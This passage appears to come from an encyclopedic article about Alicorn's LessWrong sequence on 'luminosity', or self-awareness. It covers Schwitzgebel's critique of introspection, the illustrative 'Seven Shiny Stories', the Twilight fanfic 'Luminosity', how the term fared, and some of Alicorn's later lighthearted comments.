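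He also noted that people disagree about what thinking is like, with no obvious way to settle it. In the comments on Alicorn's post, many readers said that thinking felt like talking to themselves. One experienced it as flashes of images and emotions, and another as "shaping clockworks out of clay and air, a couple of meters behind my head". These people may have very different minds, or they may be describing similar experiences badly, and their behaviour is unlikely to show which.

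Schwitzgebel's argument therefore most weakens the parts of the method that depend on describing an experience exactly. It is less of a problem for Tony's discovery that he feels drained when he skips breakfast, which requires only a rough report of his mood. It even supports Alicorn's advice to ask friends and to trust actions over intentions.

### Fiction and later comments

"Seven Shiny Stories" reached more readers than most of the posts it illustrated. In July 2010 a commenter in *Open Thread* (2010) listed the ten highest-voted of the roughly 120 LessWrong posts from the previous three months, and the list included both "Seven Shiny Stories" and *Ureshiku Naritai*. Several people told Alicorn that the stories had dramatically improved their understanding of the sequence, and a commenter copied each story under the relevant post. The stories are useful as explanations but not as evidence,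 because Alicorn decided how they would end.

By late August, LessWrong readers were discussing *Luminosity*, a much longer work of fiction in which Alicorn retells Stephenie Meyer's vampire romance *Twilight*. According to the description on the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong, Alicorn kept Meyer's world and its history but changed one thing at the start, making the heroine, Bella, a "rational self-awareness-junkie" who keeps a notebook of everything that crosses her mind. Bella's habit is the central technique of *The Spotlight*. At first the events are close to Meyer's and the main difference is in Bella's thoughts, but within a few thousand words the plot is unrecognisable. The story illustrates Alicorn's claim that people who understand their own minds will behave differently.

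The novel also brought readers to the essays. When the sequence began, one newcomer said it looked like a "weird self-help cult". A commenter in the *Luminosity Twilight Fanfic Discussion Thread* wrote that they had avoided the sequence because they took it for new-age self-help. The novel persuaded them to read the posts, which they found "extremely grounded, sensible, and level-headed".

The word "luminosity" did not last as well. From the beginning, readers had suggested "self-awareness", "lucidity" and "metacognition" as alternatives. LessWrong now describes luminosity as Alicorn's term for reflective awareness and says that more recent posts tend to use "introspection".

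Alicorn kept commenting on the site long after the sequence, usually briefly and often as a joke. In one comment, they suggested that our world would seem mundane to us whatever it contained, and that dandelions might be "some kind of Easter egg". In another, they wrote that their pancakes were fluffier when they made a double batch. They checked the arithmetic repeatedly, but the proportions were right. Eventually they realised that they were using up the baking powder faster, so it was fresher.
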